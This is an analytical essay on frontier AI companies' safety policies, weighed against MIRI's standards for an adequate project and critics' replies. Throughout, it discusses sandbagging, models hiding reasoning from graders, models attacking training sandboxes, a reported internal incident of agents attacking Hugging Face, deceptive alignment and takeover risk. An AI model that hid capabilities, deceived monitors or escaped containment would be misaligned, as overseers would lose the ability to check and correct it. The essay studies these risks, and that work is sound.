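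These events do not appear to have changed MIRI's judgment of the companies. The reasons Yudkowsky and Soares gave in 2025 would apply even to executives who sincerely want to slow down, because those executives would still not know how to align a superintelligence and would still decide whether to build one.

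## The companies' case for building at the frontier

The executives who asked for restraint in 2026 still intended to keep building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in two essays that autumn. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make parts of the same case in their documents.

### Why a company that fears AI would build it

The argument starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that refusing to build it would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He thinks the benefits could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. On this view, one company achieves little by pausing alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, repeats a news report in which Anthropic said that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating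 the wider deliberation that is missing.

If somebody will build powerful AI, it matters who does and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He also thinks one careful company can improve the others, because they can copy its published safety methods and have to compete with it for staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

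MIRI largely shares the premise that AI is coming anyway, but it thinks even the best company's standards are too low. In 2023, Soares gave every safety policy an F. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is a bad trade if the top is "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence and that being ahead accelerates the field. Each time a company acts on the premise that AI is coming anyway, it therefore helps make that premise true.

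Amodei also claims that safety research needs frontier models. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan works only if the lessons from weaker models still hold above those levels, and MIRI denies that they will.

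The companies also expect to find and fix problems step by step. OpenAI writes in *Safety at every step* that it uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer and that "Building safe AI isn't one and done". Engineers improve most products this way, and it has worked tolerably well so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. He adapted the post from an internal Anthropic document, and wrote it to explain why he is still very worried about future models.

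### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic turned the step-by-step approach into a rule in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, no company had published a policy of this kind before. It rests on commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we must have these safeguards":

1. Anthropic names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to somebody with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon.
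2. It tests new models for the capability. Under the first version, it also had to test during training whenever effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold.
3. If a model has the capability, or Anthropic cannot rule it out, a higher AI Safety Level (ASL) applies. ASL-3, for example, requires stronger barriers to misuse and stronger protection of the model's weights against theft.
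4. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic holds the model back, and may have to stop training more capable ones until they are.

The rule is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing about the future. A sceptic who thinks models will never help anyone make a weapon can still promise safeguards in case they do. But the rule protects people only if the tests reveal the capability in time and somebody knows how to build the safeguard. Engineers have long experience of protecting files from thieves, but no comparable experience of protecting people from a system with bad goals of its own, and Anthropic's policy was less specific about this second problem. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, which sets the plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI side by side, quotes the policy's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks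 from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The requirement describes the argument Anthropic would have to make, but does not establish that anyone can make it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar method. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI was still developing tests for some risks, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. This leaves a gap in the method, because a model that hides a capability may never trigger the safeguards for it.

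### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. But Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not follow similar rules.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do by itself. The company's part includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which outside reviewers examine in some cases. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.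 Version 3.4, which followed in July, keeps the same structure.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It had found that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger. It had hoped that governments would turn such policies into law, but most had not. It also doubted that any company could meet the security requirements of the highest levels without government help. It argued that if the careful developers stopped in these circumstances, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

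These are good reasons to think that a unilateral pause would greatly harm Anthropic and might achieve little. But they were nearly as good in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals and no law bound them. A pledge is meant to hold when keeping it becomes difficult, and Anthropic changed this one after deciding that it might not be able to meet the conditions. GovAI was more forgiving, because it thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments that a company will not follow. It also valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

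According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. This condition is hard to apply because each company can say that its rival has already created the danger and that its own model adds little.

### From Superalignment to safety cases

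A threshold policy depends on someone inventing safeguards for superintelligence, and in July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to have AI do much of this work. It created a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

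The team did produce research, including an experiment published that December in which a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4. This was a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below GPT-4's full ability. The experiment measured competence at tasks with known answers and did not involve a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

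Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year into the team's four-year plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent. This suggests that a company may not keep a promise of resources when nobody outside can enforce it. It shows little about whether AI can do alignment research, because OpenAI did not carry out the plan.

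OpenAI's next large proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, expressed more uncertainty. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the evidence-based argument that safety-critical industries use to justify a risk. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

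Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training tasks so that a model does not earn rewards for cheating, and penalise it when it tries. The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that learns to please a grader through its reasoning may also learn to hide things in it. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments where models train. They should keep records that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system should pause a run automatically before a misaligned action leads to harm.

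An engineer could check most of these measures, which makes them more useful than a general promise to be careful. Mowshowitz did not know whether they would be enough, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he judged that a company fully implementing them would be "miles ahead" of current practice. The measures apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, and work best on a model that people can still monitor and contain. They therefore leave open MIRI's question about what happens when a model becomes too capable for its monitors.

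### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind answered that question more directly than the others in April 2025, when Rohin Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They planned for AI that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and thought developers could plausibly build it by 2030. They focused on misuse, in which a person uses the AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend.

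They proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well. People may be unable to judge its work unaided, so AI systems would help, for example by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. The second is to assume that the training has failed and treat the model like an untrusted employee. Developers restrict its access, monitor what it does and send suspicious actions to a person or another AI for review. The second line is a reasonable reply to the complaint that companies simply hope for the best.

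The paper states the assumptions behind this approach, as MIRI has long asked developers to do. The most important is "approximate continuity", which means that capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If this holds, developers can test each defence on systems slightly weaker than the ones they fear. Soares directly rejects this assumption when he predicts a "sharp left turn". The paper also favours methods that developers can quickly add to current training. It describes itself as a research agenda with many open problems and does not claim to show how to align a system far beyond human ability.

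### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's first essay, on 12 September 2026, added the claim that careful building now requires slower building. Two developments had convinced him: AI was speeding up the creation of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
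- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Infobae also pointed out that this lets others check Anthropic's actions but does not slow the company down. Mowshowitz wrote after the second essay that the laboratories were not giving evaluators full access, partly to protect their own intellectual property.

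Other company heads quickly agreed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes Sam Altman promising the same access at OpenAI and Elon Musk writing "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not address the danger Amodei described, since the Hugging Face agents did their damage during an internal test. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went on to plan a joint standards body for early 2027.

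In Part 2, on 30 November, Amodei quantified the idea and proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

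Häggström assumed, for argument's sake, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. The waits in Anthropic's voluntary experiment would then add up to 84 days, far short of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. The waits in his proposed law would add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower part of that range. Even that estimate is generous, because a company could continue other research during the wait.

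OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor their models before crossing the first limit. OpenAI proposed to measure progress partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI left open who would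 enforce the limits.

### What the companies concede and what they deny

The companies now agree with much of MIRI's description of the problem. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*). Amodei wrote that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. Altman and Brockman accept that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. None of the four claims to have a finished plan for superintelligence.

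They still deny that this calls for a halt. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. MIRI's proposal, if it worked, would remove the concern about authoritarian states, since a worldwide halt would bind them too. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The benefits are a weak reason to continue unless AI can be built safely, because people can't enjoy them if the system kills them. Amodei's case against a global halt thus depends mostly on his belief that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why he holds it. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he named no result that would change its mind.

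The companies say much less about whether they are adequate projects in MIRI's sense. Their documents cover parts of the six dimensions:

| Dimension | What the companies' documents offer | What the 2017 standard adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Named bodies review high-risk decisions, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind's safety councils and a committee of OpenAI's board | Everyone in command understands the danger and will not undo the safeguards |
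| Closure | Little beyond the protection of model weights and sensitive details | Ideas stay in a silo unless the whole project needs them |
| Opsec | Security that rises with capability; sandboxes and unalterable records during training | Protection against major governments; clearance-style screening of all members |
| Common good commitment | Statements about broad benefits and human control | Explicit long-run commitment, with moral humility that affects policy |
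| Alignment mindset | Affirmative cases, safety cases and investigations of incidents | A proven technical lead who can find deep flaws and has the authority to act |
| Requisite resources | Proposals to create time by agreement or law | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The companies come closest to meeting MIRI's criteria on operational security, although Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers and left the most sophisticated state attackers out of scope. The companies and MIRI want partly opposite things on closure, the criterion that concerns secrecy. Embedded evaluators make a company's promises easier to check, but they also increase the number of people who know its secrets. MIRI wanted secrecy mainly for ideas that make AI more capable, so a company could publish its safety methods and still meet this criterion,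 provided it can tell those methods apart from ideas that advance capabilities.

Command is a larger omission from the frameworks. They name who reviews a decision, but the companies write the rules themselves and can change them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. Anthropic had a board and a trust to oversee its policy when it gave up its pledge to pause.

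## Critics who expect imperfect projects to be enough

Some people who work on AI risk agree with MIRI that the companies are careless and have no sound plan, but think humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving. They deny that survival depends on anyone meeting a standard like the one MIRI set in 2017.

### Karnofsky's case for luck

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a former member of OpenAI's board, imagined a future with almost none of what Yudkowsky calls "dignity", in which the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI stop growing and have no surprising insights. He still put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent. He did not think this was a reason to relax, because he believed humanity was in the middle of the logistic success curve, where extra effort changes the odds most.

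Karnofsky thought the burden of proof lay with the pessimists, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and his assumptions rule out very little. Soares takes the opposite view, because he thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and people would have to steer a narrow course to avoid them. Neither starting point settles much, so Karnofsky also described how things might go well.

First, developers have to build safe AI systems of roughly human ability. They train a model to predict huge amounts of text and then reward it for answers that people like. Karnofsky thought this method was probably dangerous by default, but that it could work. A model that has read so much may already have the ordinary human concept of doing what its supervisor wants, and a little reward training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Fooling the supervisor might be too hard for a system of human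 ability if the company carries out basic audits. The risk is lower still if people approve each step of the work and not only the result.

Karnofsky considered the models of early 2023 favourable in this respect because their training was mostly text prediction, with very little reward training. He guessed that this would get worse. By 2026, reward training mattered enough for OpenAI to build its proposal on safety cases around it, so conditions are now somewhat less favourable to his argument.

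He also listed precautions that require no new ideas. Companies could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could attack their own models heavily, if only to avoid lawsuits. They could train models on their internal states, although this might teach them to disguise those states.

Next, somebody has to stop everyone else from deploying something dangerous. Safe AIs of human ability could help, because a company can run many copies and set them to work on alignment, on evidence of danger and on monitoring. Other copies would be making AI more capable. But Karnofsky pointed out that the safety work does not have to keep pace for long. One success might be enough:

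- Researchers find a cheap alignment method that still works on stronger systems, and most developers adopt it.
- Someone demonstrates the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards.
- AIs become so good at finding and patching security holes that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

Any of these could leave misaligned AIs heavily outnumbered, and the aligned majority could then help people keep them outnumbered. Safety would no longer depend on the lone project for which Yudkowsky wrote the 2017 criteria. If aligned systems are at work throughout the economy, one stolen model need not end the world, and a company might survive a leak that would have been fatal in his scenario. The argument assumes that aligning a human-level system is easy. Karnofsky called that plausible, but said it was also plausible that the problem is "fiendishly hard".

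He answered three objections: that AI might surpass human ability too quickly for anyone to use the helpful stage, that even a human-level system might need ambitious goals of its own, and that attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could still cause a catastrophe. He thought each was less than 50 percent likely to be right, but together they could still leave a large risk. If each had a 49 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 13 percent. At 30 percent each, it would be about 34 percent.

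Karnofsky judged the companies almost as harshly as MIRI did. He expected gameable standards, imperfect security, and incompetent or reckless people inside even the best laboratories. But he thought that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, including organisations he had helped to build, and that a bed net full of holes can still save someone from malaria. His examples include the eradication of smallpox, where health workers could fail in one place and go back. They support his case only if mistakes with AI can also be corrected. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, a reader gave less encouraging examples, saying that social media companies had made comparatively little effort to prevent harm to society and that the food industry had done no better with obesity.

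### What Christiano thinks people can learn in time

Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky had once been willing to consider for technical command of a project, answered *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of *AGI Ruin*, including that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that no current plan was particularly likely to work without much iteration. He admitted that he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them.

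The most important disagreement concerns the first critical try. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but he thinks they can learn from experiments before then. For example, while systems are still too weak to do much harm, researchers can study how one might behave well only to deceive its operators. He expects developers to keep training systems as they become smarter, so no system would have to go straight from a weak training environment to a powerful role. He also expects people to see slightly weaker versions of anything dangerous, because training rewards impressive performance and so selects against systems that hide their abilities.

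Christiano also thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He expects people to be able to check its work, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky and Soares later disputed this, arguing that reviewers who keep asking for new proposals will eventually miss a flaw in one. Their objection is strongest where a mistake would take years to show.

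Christiano was more pessimistic about institutions than about the science. In most fields, he thought, failure forces people to change their methods, but companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affected the scientific one less. His relative optimism about the science therefore makes the companies' conduct more important, because a company has to choose to look for the lessons and act on them. He did not count on companies doing so. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence. A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that nobody can sell an AI that runs a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. That would encourage companies to fix the failures their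 customers notice.

Christiano also rejected the pivotal act. A laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He preferred ordinary political influence, though he thought it would be difficult. Aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually by advancing research, demonstrating the risk, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. If he is right, much of the reason for a two-year lead disappears. He also doubted that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants, but agreed that starting with a plan that could work on paper would be much better.

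Yudkowsky seems to have replied only briefly. A commenter who described himself as the first to say that "everybody's dead" asked why another reader had kept a list of disagreements private. He also looked for a simple list of problems in a report that Christiano had cited, but did not find one. Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that even perfectly competent institutions would prevent only the embarrassing failures. Unforeseeable failures might still occur for as long as dangerous systems are running, so the length of that period matters.

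It also matters how soon a singularity, meaning runaway technological change driven by AI, begins. Christiano put the chance of one at about 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. A commenter with shorter forecasts took this to imply thirteen more years of alignment research, probably some treaties, and minor disasters to learn from. The commenter would put the chance of a good outcome in such a world above half, but did not expect to live in it. A contributor to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought that a breakthrough in generating training data might disrupt gradual progress. It would mainly affect how hard it is to stop at a system that does research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. That difficulty matters to anyone who hopes to use such systems to defend against misaligned AI.

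### Accepting the odds and rejecting the attitude

Ladish disliked MIRI's mood but did not lower its standard for an adequate project. He granted, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log-odds of survival. He objected to calling this "dying with dignity", which made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting.

Ladish preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by just trying to limit the damage, so a better player works out which unlikely draws could still win the game and plays for those. Ladish thought Yudkowsky had the same strategy with a different attitude, but found that hope helped him get to work in the morning.

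Yudkowsky had warned of a risk that applies to Ladish's version, that people will bet on whichever unlikely outcome they find comfortable. Ladish answered that they have to find a real out first, meaning a way they could actually succeed, and may have to spend most of their time looking for one. He also thought that any workable plan would need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. By that reasoning, someone could work on improving security at a company they consider far from adequate.

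### Two responses to the 2025 book

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, recommended their book to general readers but was not persuaded by its thesis. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But Yudkowsky and Soares often make the claim without those conditions. Superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after people have used powerful AI for years and grown accustomed to seeing it do harmful things that nobody intended. The unconditional claim also requires that none of this would change the outcome, and Shlegeris found almost nothing about that in the book. He thinks people will have many chances to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives, and that most effort should go into using them.

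He also thought the book failed to answer the best plans for having AI do alignment research. He conceded that those plans were basically unpublished, so it would have been hard for Yudkowsky and Soares to anticipate this complaint. A commenter compared his position to going from alchemy to a moon landing that succeeds on the first attempt, in about three years, and after some thought called it only "moderately crazy".

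Shlegeris did not base his hopes on the companies' competence. Even in the book's fictional takeover, where the authors generally try to portray a responsible company, he noticed that the company did not take precautions he would have taken with a team of ten. He would have fully supported a weaker thesis: survival is uncertain, and many of the reasons for hope require every company with dangerous models to take competent precautions, which they may well not do. Each company would have to meet a lower standard than the 2017 criteria set, but more companies would have to meet it. MIRI had once hoped that a single adequate project could carry out a pivotal act before the others caught up. Without such an act, a failure at any company with a dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

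The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, put the risk at between 1 and 10 percent in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He wants to try "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the period when AI accelerates its own development. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger acceleration. He asked how MIRI could be so confident that present work will not be enough, even with help from systems close to AGI and any extra time gained by keeping those systems under control.

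According to Shlegeris, MacAskill considers the companies reckless and incompetent relative to the stakes, but is still more optimistic about what will happen. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had thought MacAskill saw the leading laboratories as sensible, and acknowledged that he had misread him. MIRI's answer is that today's work is relevant but insufficient. Bensinger added that MIRI cares far more about agreement that the laboratories are irresponsible and that governments need to step in than about whether the risk is 20 to 50 percent or higher. Shlegeris replied that the book had still put the stronger claim at its centre.

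Another participant turned MacAskill's question around and asked why anyone should be confident that the work *will* be enough. Both questions are fair. It makes sense for someone who can't answer either to try many measures at once, but they have no reason to trust a company that says it can proceed safely.

### What a careful company would have to be like

Gradual progress helps only if companies make use of it. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the website LessWrong, examined this problem in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023). Under the plan he discussed, a company builds weak AI, uses it to find alignment techniques, and relies on those techniques to keep stronger AI in check while the company makes further progress. Arnold assumed that the technical side could work, but he pointed out a rarely stated requirement that the company apply its techniques consistently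 and stop if the next system would be too dangerous.

Everyone with power, including engineers who could take their knowledge to a competitor, has to regard being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. If they do not, Arnold wrote, the plan is in effect to build AGI and cause a catastrophe. MIRI's criterion of trustworthy command dealt mainly with boards and technical leaders. Arnold added the ordinary difficulties of management:

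- Employees who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around slow procedures.
- Managers find idle teams awkward and may let them drift back to making AI more capable.
- Staff who do not know what a pause would mean for their jobs may put pressure on managers not to call one.
- Researchers who disagree with a pause can leave and continue elsewhere.

These problems would arise even if AI developed as slowly as Christiano hoped. A company therefore needs a plan for pausing that its employees know about and accept long before it has to pause.

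Arnold looked for models among high-reliability organisations, which do complex and dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. The standard examples in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) are a nuclear power plant, air traffic control, and a nuclear aircraft carrier with a crew of mostly 20-year-olds. Their staff study near misses, distrust simple explanations, watch what is actually happening, practise recovering from surprises, and let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank. By contrast, NASA staff classified the damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a maintenance matter, a "tile problem", and so took it less seriously than they should have.

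After about ten hours of reading, Arnold was unsure how much of this applies to AI. A carrier crew does roughly the same thing every day and soon finds out about mistakes, while researchers do new things and may not notice a failure for a long time. Letting the experts decide could even backfire, because the best AI designers may lack alignment mindset. He thought Yudkowsky's six dimensions set an even higher standard, since they describe a company that a researcher could feel good about joining.

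Arnold used hospitals to estimate roughly how long such a change takes. A group of five hospitals in Iowa reported that serious safety events had fallen to zero, which took eight years by his 2023 account and nine by his earlier one. An AI company that started in March 2023 and needed eight years would finish in 2031, and Arnold noted that Shane Legg of DeepMind had given even odds of AGI by 2030. The comparison is weak, as Arnold partly acknowledged. He did not fully believe the figures or know exactly what they measured. A young company may also find it easier to start with good habits than an old hospital does to acquire them, which is why he advised new AI companies to stay small until they had a sound culture.

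Biology laboratories seemed a closer match. A former worker told Arnold that staff generally do as little for safety as they can get away with, and that leaders argue for the lowest safety category they can defend. In the LessWrong discussion of Arnold's 2023 post, a reader whose wife had worked with the COVID virus in a high-security laboratory said that staff there needed about a month of training and an exam to get in, but still put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits. These are anecdotes, but they come from a field where everybody knows the material is dangerous. Arnold thought AI laboratories were far below that standard.

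To Arnold, people at AI companies seemed to rank this kind of reliability among their top seven priorities, and he thought it had to be in the top three. He admitted that he had little support for this beyond a decade of trying to change how groups behave. One commenter doubted that a company could put reliability first and still get started. Another predicted that any company with a highly developed safety culture would turn out to be overseen by a government regulator. Arnold accepted that regulation might help, but he thought pointless rules teach people to ignore rules, and he could not imagine realistic regulations that would be enough for AGI.

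An engineer in the same discussion suggested chip and self-driving car companies as better models, because they create new products and can lose billions if they release a faulty one. They often have a separate testing team, larger than the design team, that tries to find as many serious faults as possible. They also release in stages, so a self-driving car may at first drive only in certain places and weather. An AI company could copy all of this, but doing so would protect people only if each stage gave a fair indication of what would happen in the next.

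### Whether small failures warn of large ones

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, doubts that imperfect projects will be enough. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he drew on his years at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor package to operate inside the Sun's corona. They could test it for heat and radiation in advance, but it still had to work the first time it got there. They relied on a detailed understanding of the device, and AI developers lack that kind of understanding of their systems.

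Byrnes compares current testing to driving a car slowly around a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be 99.99 percent reliable there and still crash at high speed in cold rain. He thinks small steps do not solve this, because a world with millions of fast, coordinated AGIs will be very different from any safe test. Testing a nuclear bomb at a tenth of its full power, then at two tenths, would likewise teach people little about whether the full bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

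The comparison with a bomb is good only if the failure has no smaller version. Christiano expects smaller versions, such as systems that try to deceive people before they are good at it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, whose author does not claim to speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, argues against this expectation on the grounds that general intelligence is all or nothing. In a weak AGI, older and more specialised parts would still produce most of the behaviour, so developers would learn to align those parts, and their methods would fail once the general part took over. By the same reasoning, an AI too limited to scheme would also be too limited to help much with research, so developers would never get the assistants that Karnofsky and Christiano hope for.

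This view rests largely on analogies, such as one to the mathematical property that lets a single computer run any program. It has become harder to hold in its simplest form since Amodei reported in 2026 that AI was already speeding up the creation of its successors. But faster engineering is not the same as progress on alignment, where answers are harder for people to check.

Byrnes wrote partly in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had imagined hundreds of pages specifying how an AI should behave and what errors are acceptable. A commenter pointed out that much safety work on current systems consists of writing such a document, which grows as the models improve. Byrnes answers that nobody can write one for an AI that founds and runs new kinds of business, because such an AI is valuable for doing things nobody has thought of. He thinks the specification would have to cover the AI's motives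 instead, and he does not know how to write that either. He also believes that existing and likely future AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for such rigorous engineering, and that they generally don't even want to do it. He cites Yudkowsky's six dimensions in support but does not grade any company on them.

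## What the record shows on command, commitment, closure, opsec and lead

Outsiders can do some of the grading that Byrnes left undone. Companies leave public evidence on five of the six dimensions in stock-market filings, published policies, released models and benchmark scores. The sixth, alignment mindset, is harder to see because it depends on the private judgment of a few people. The evidence on the other five is patchy, but it is enough to roughly test MIRI's verdict and to see how much of the case MIRI made itself.

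### Who can stop a company

In an adequate project, everyone in command understands the danger and will not undo the safeguards. Yudkowsky wanted the chain of command to be trustworthy in both "legal and pragmatic control". OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as CEO within days after most employees threatened to quit.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it, explaining only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned five days later. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Helen Toner, whose place on it Soares had welcomed a year earlier. The board did not say that it had acted over safety, so the episode does not show how a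 dispute over safety would have ended. But such a board would probably struggle to keep a profitable model switched off, since it could not make a chief executive's dismissal last a week.

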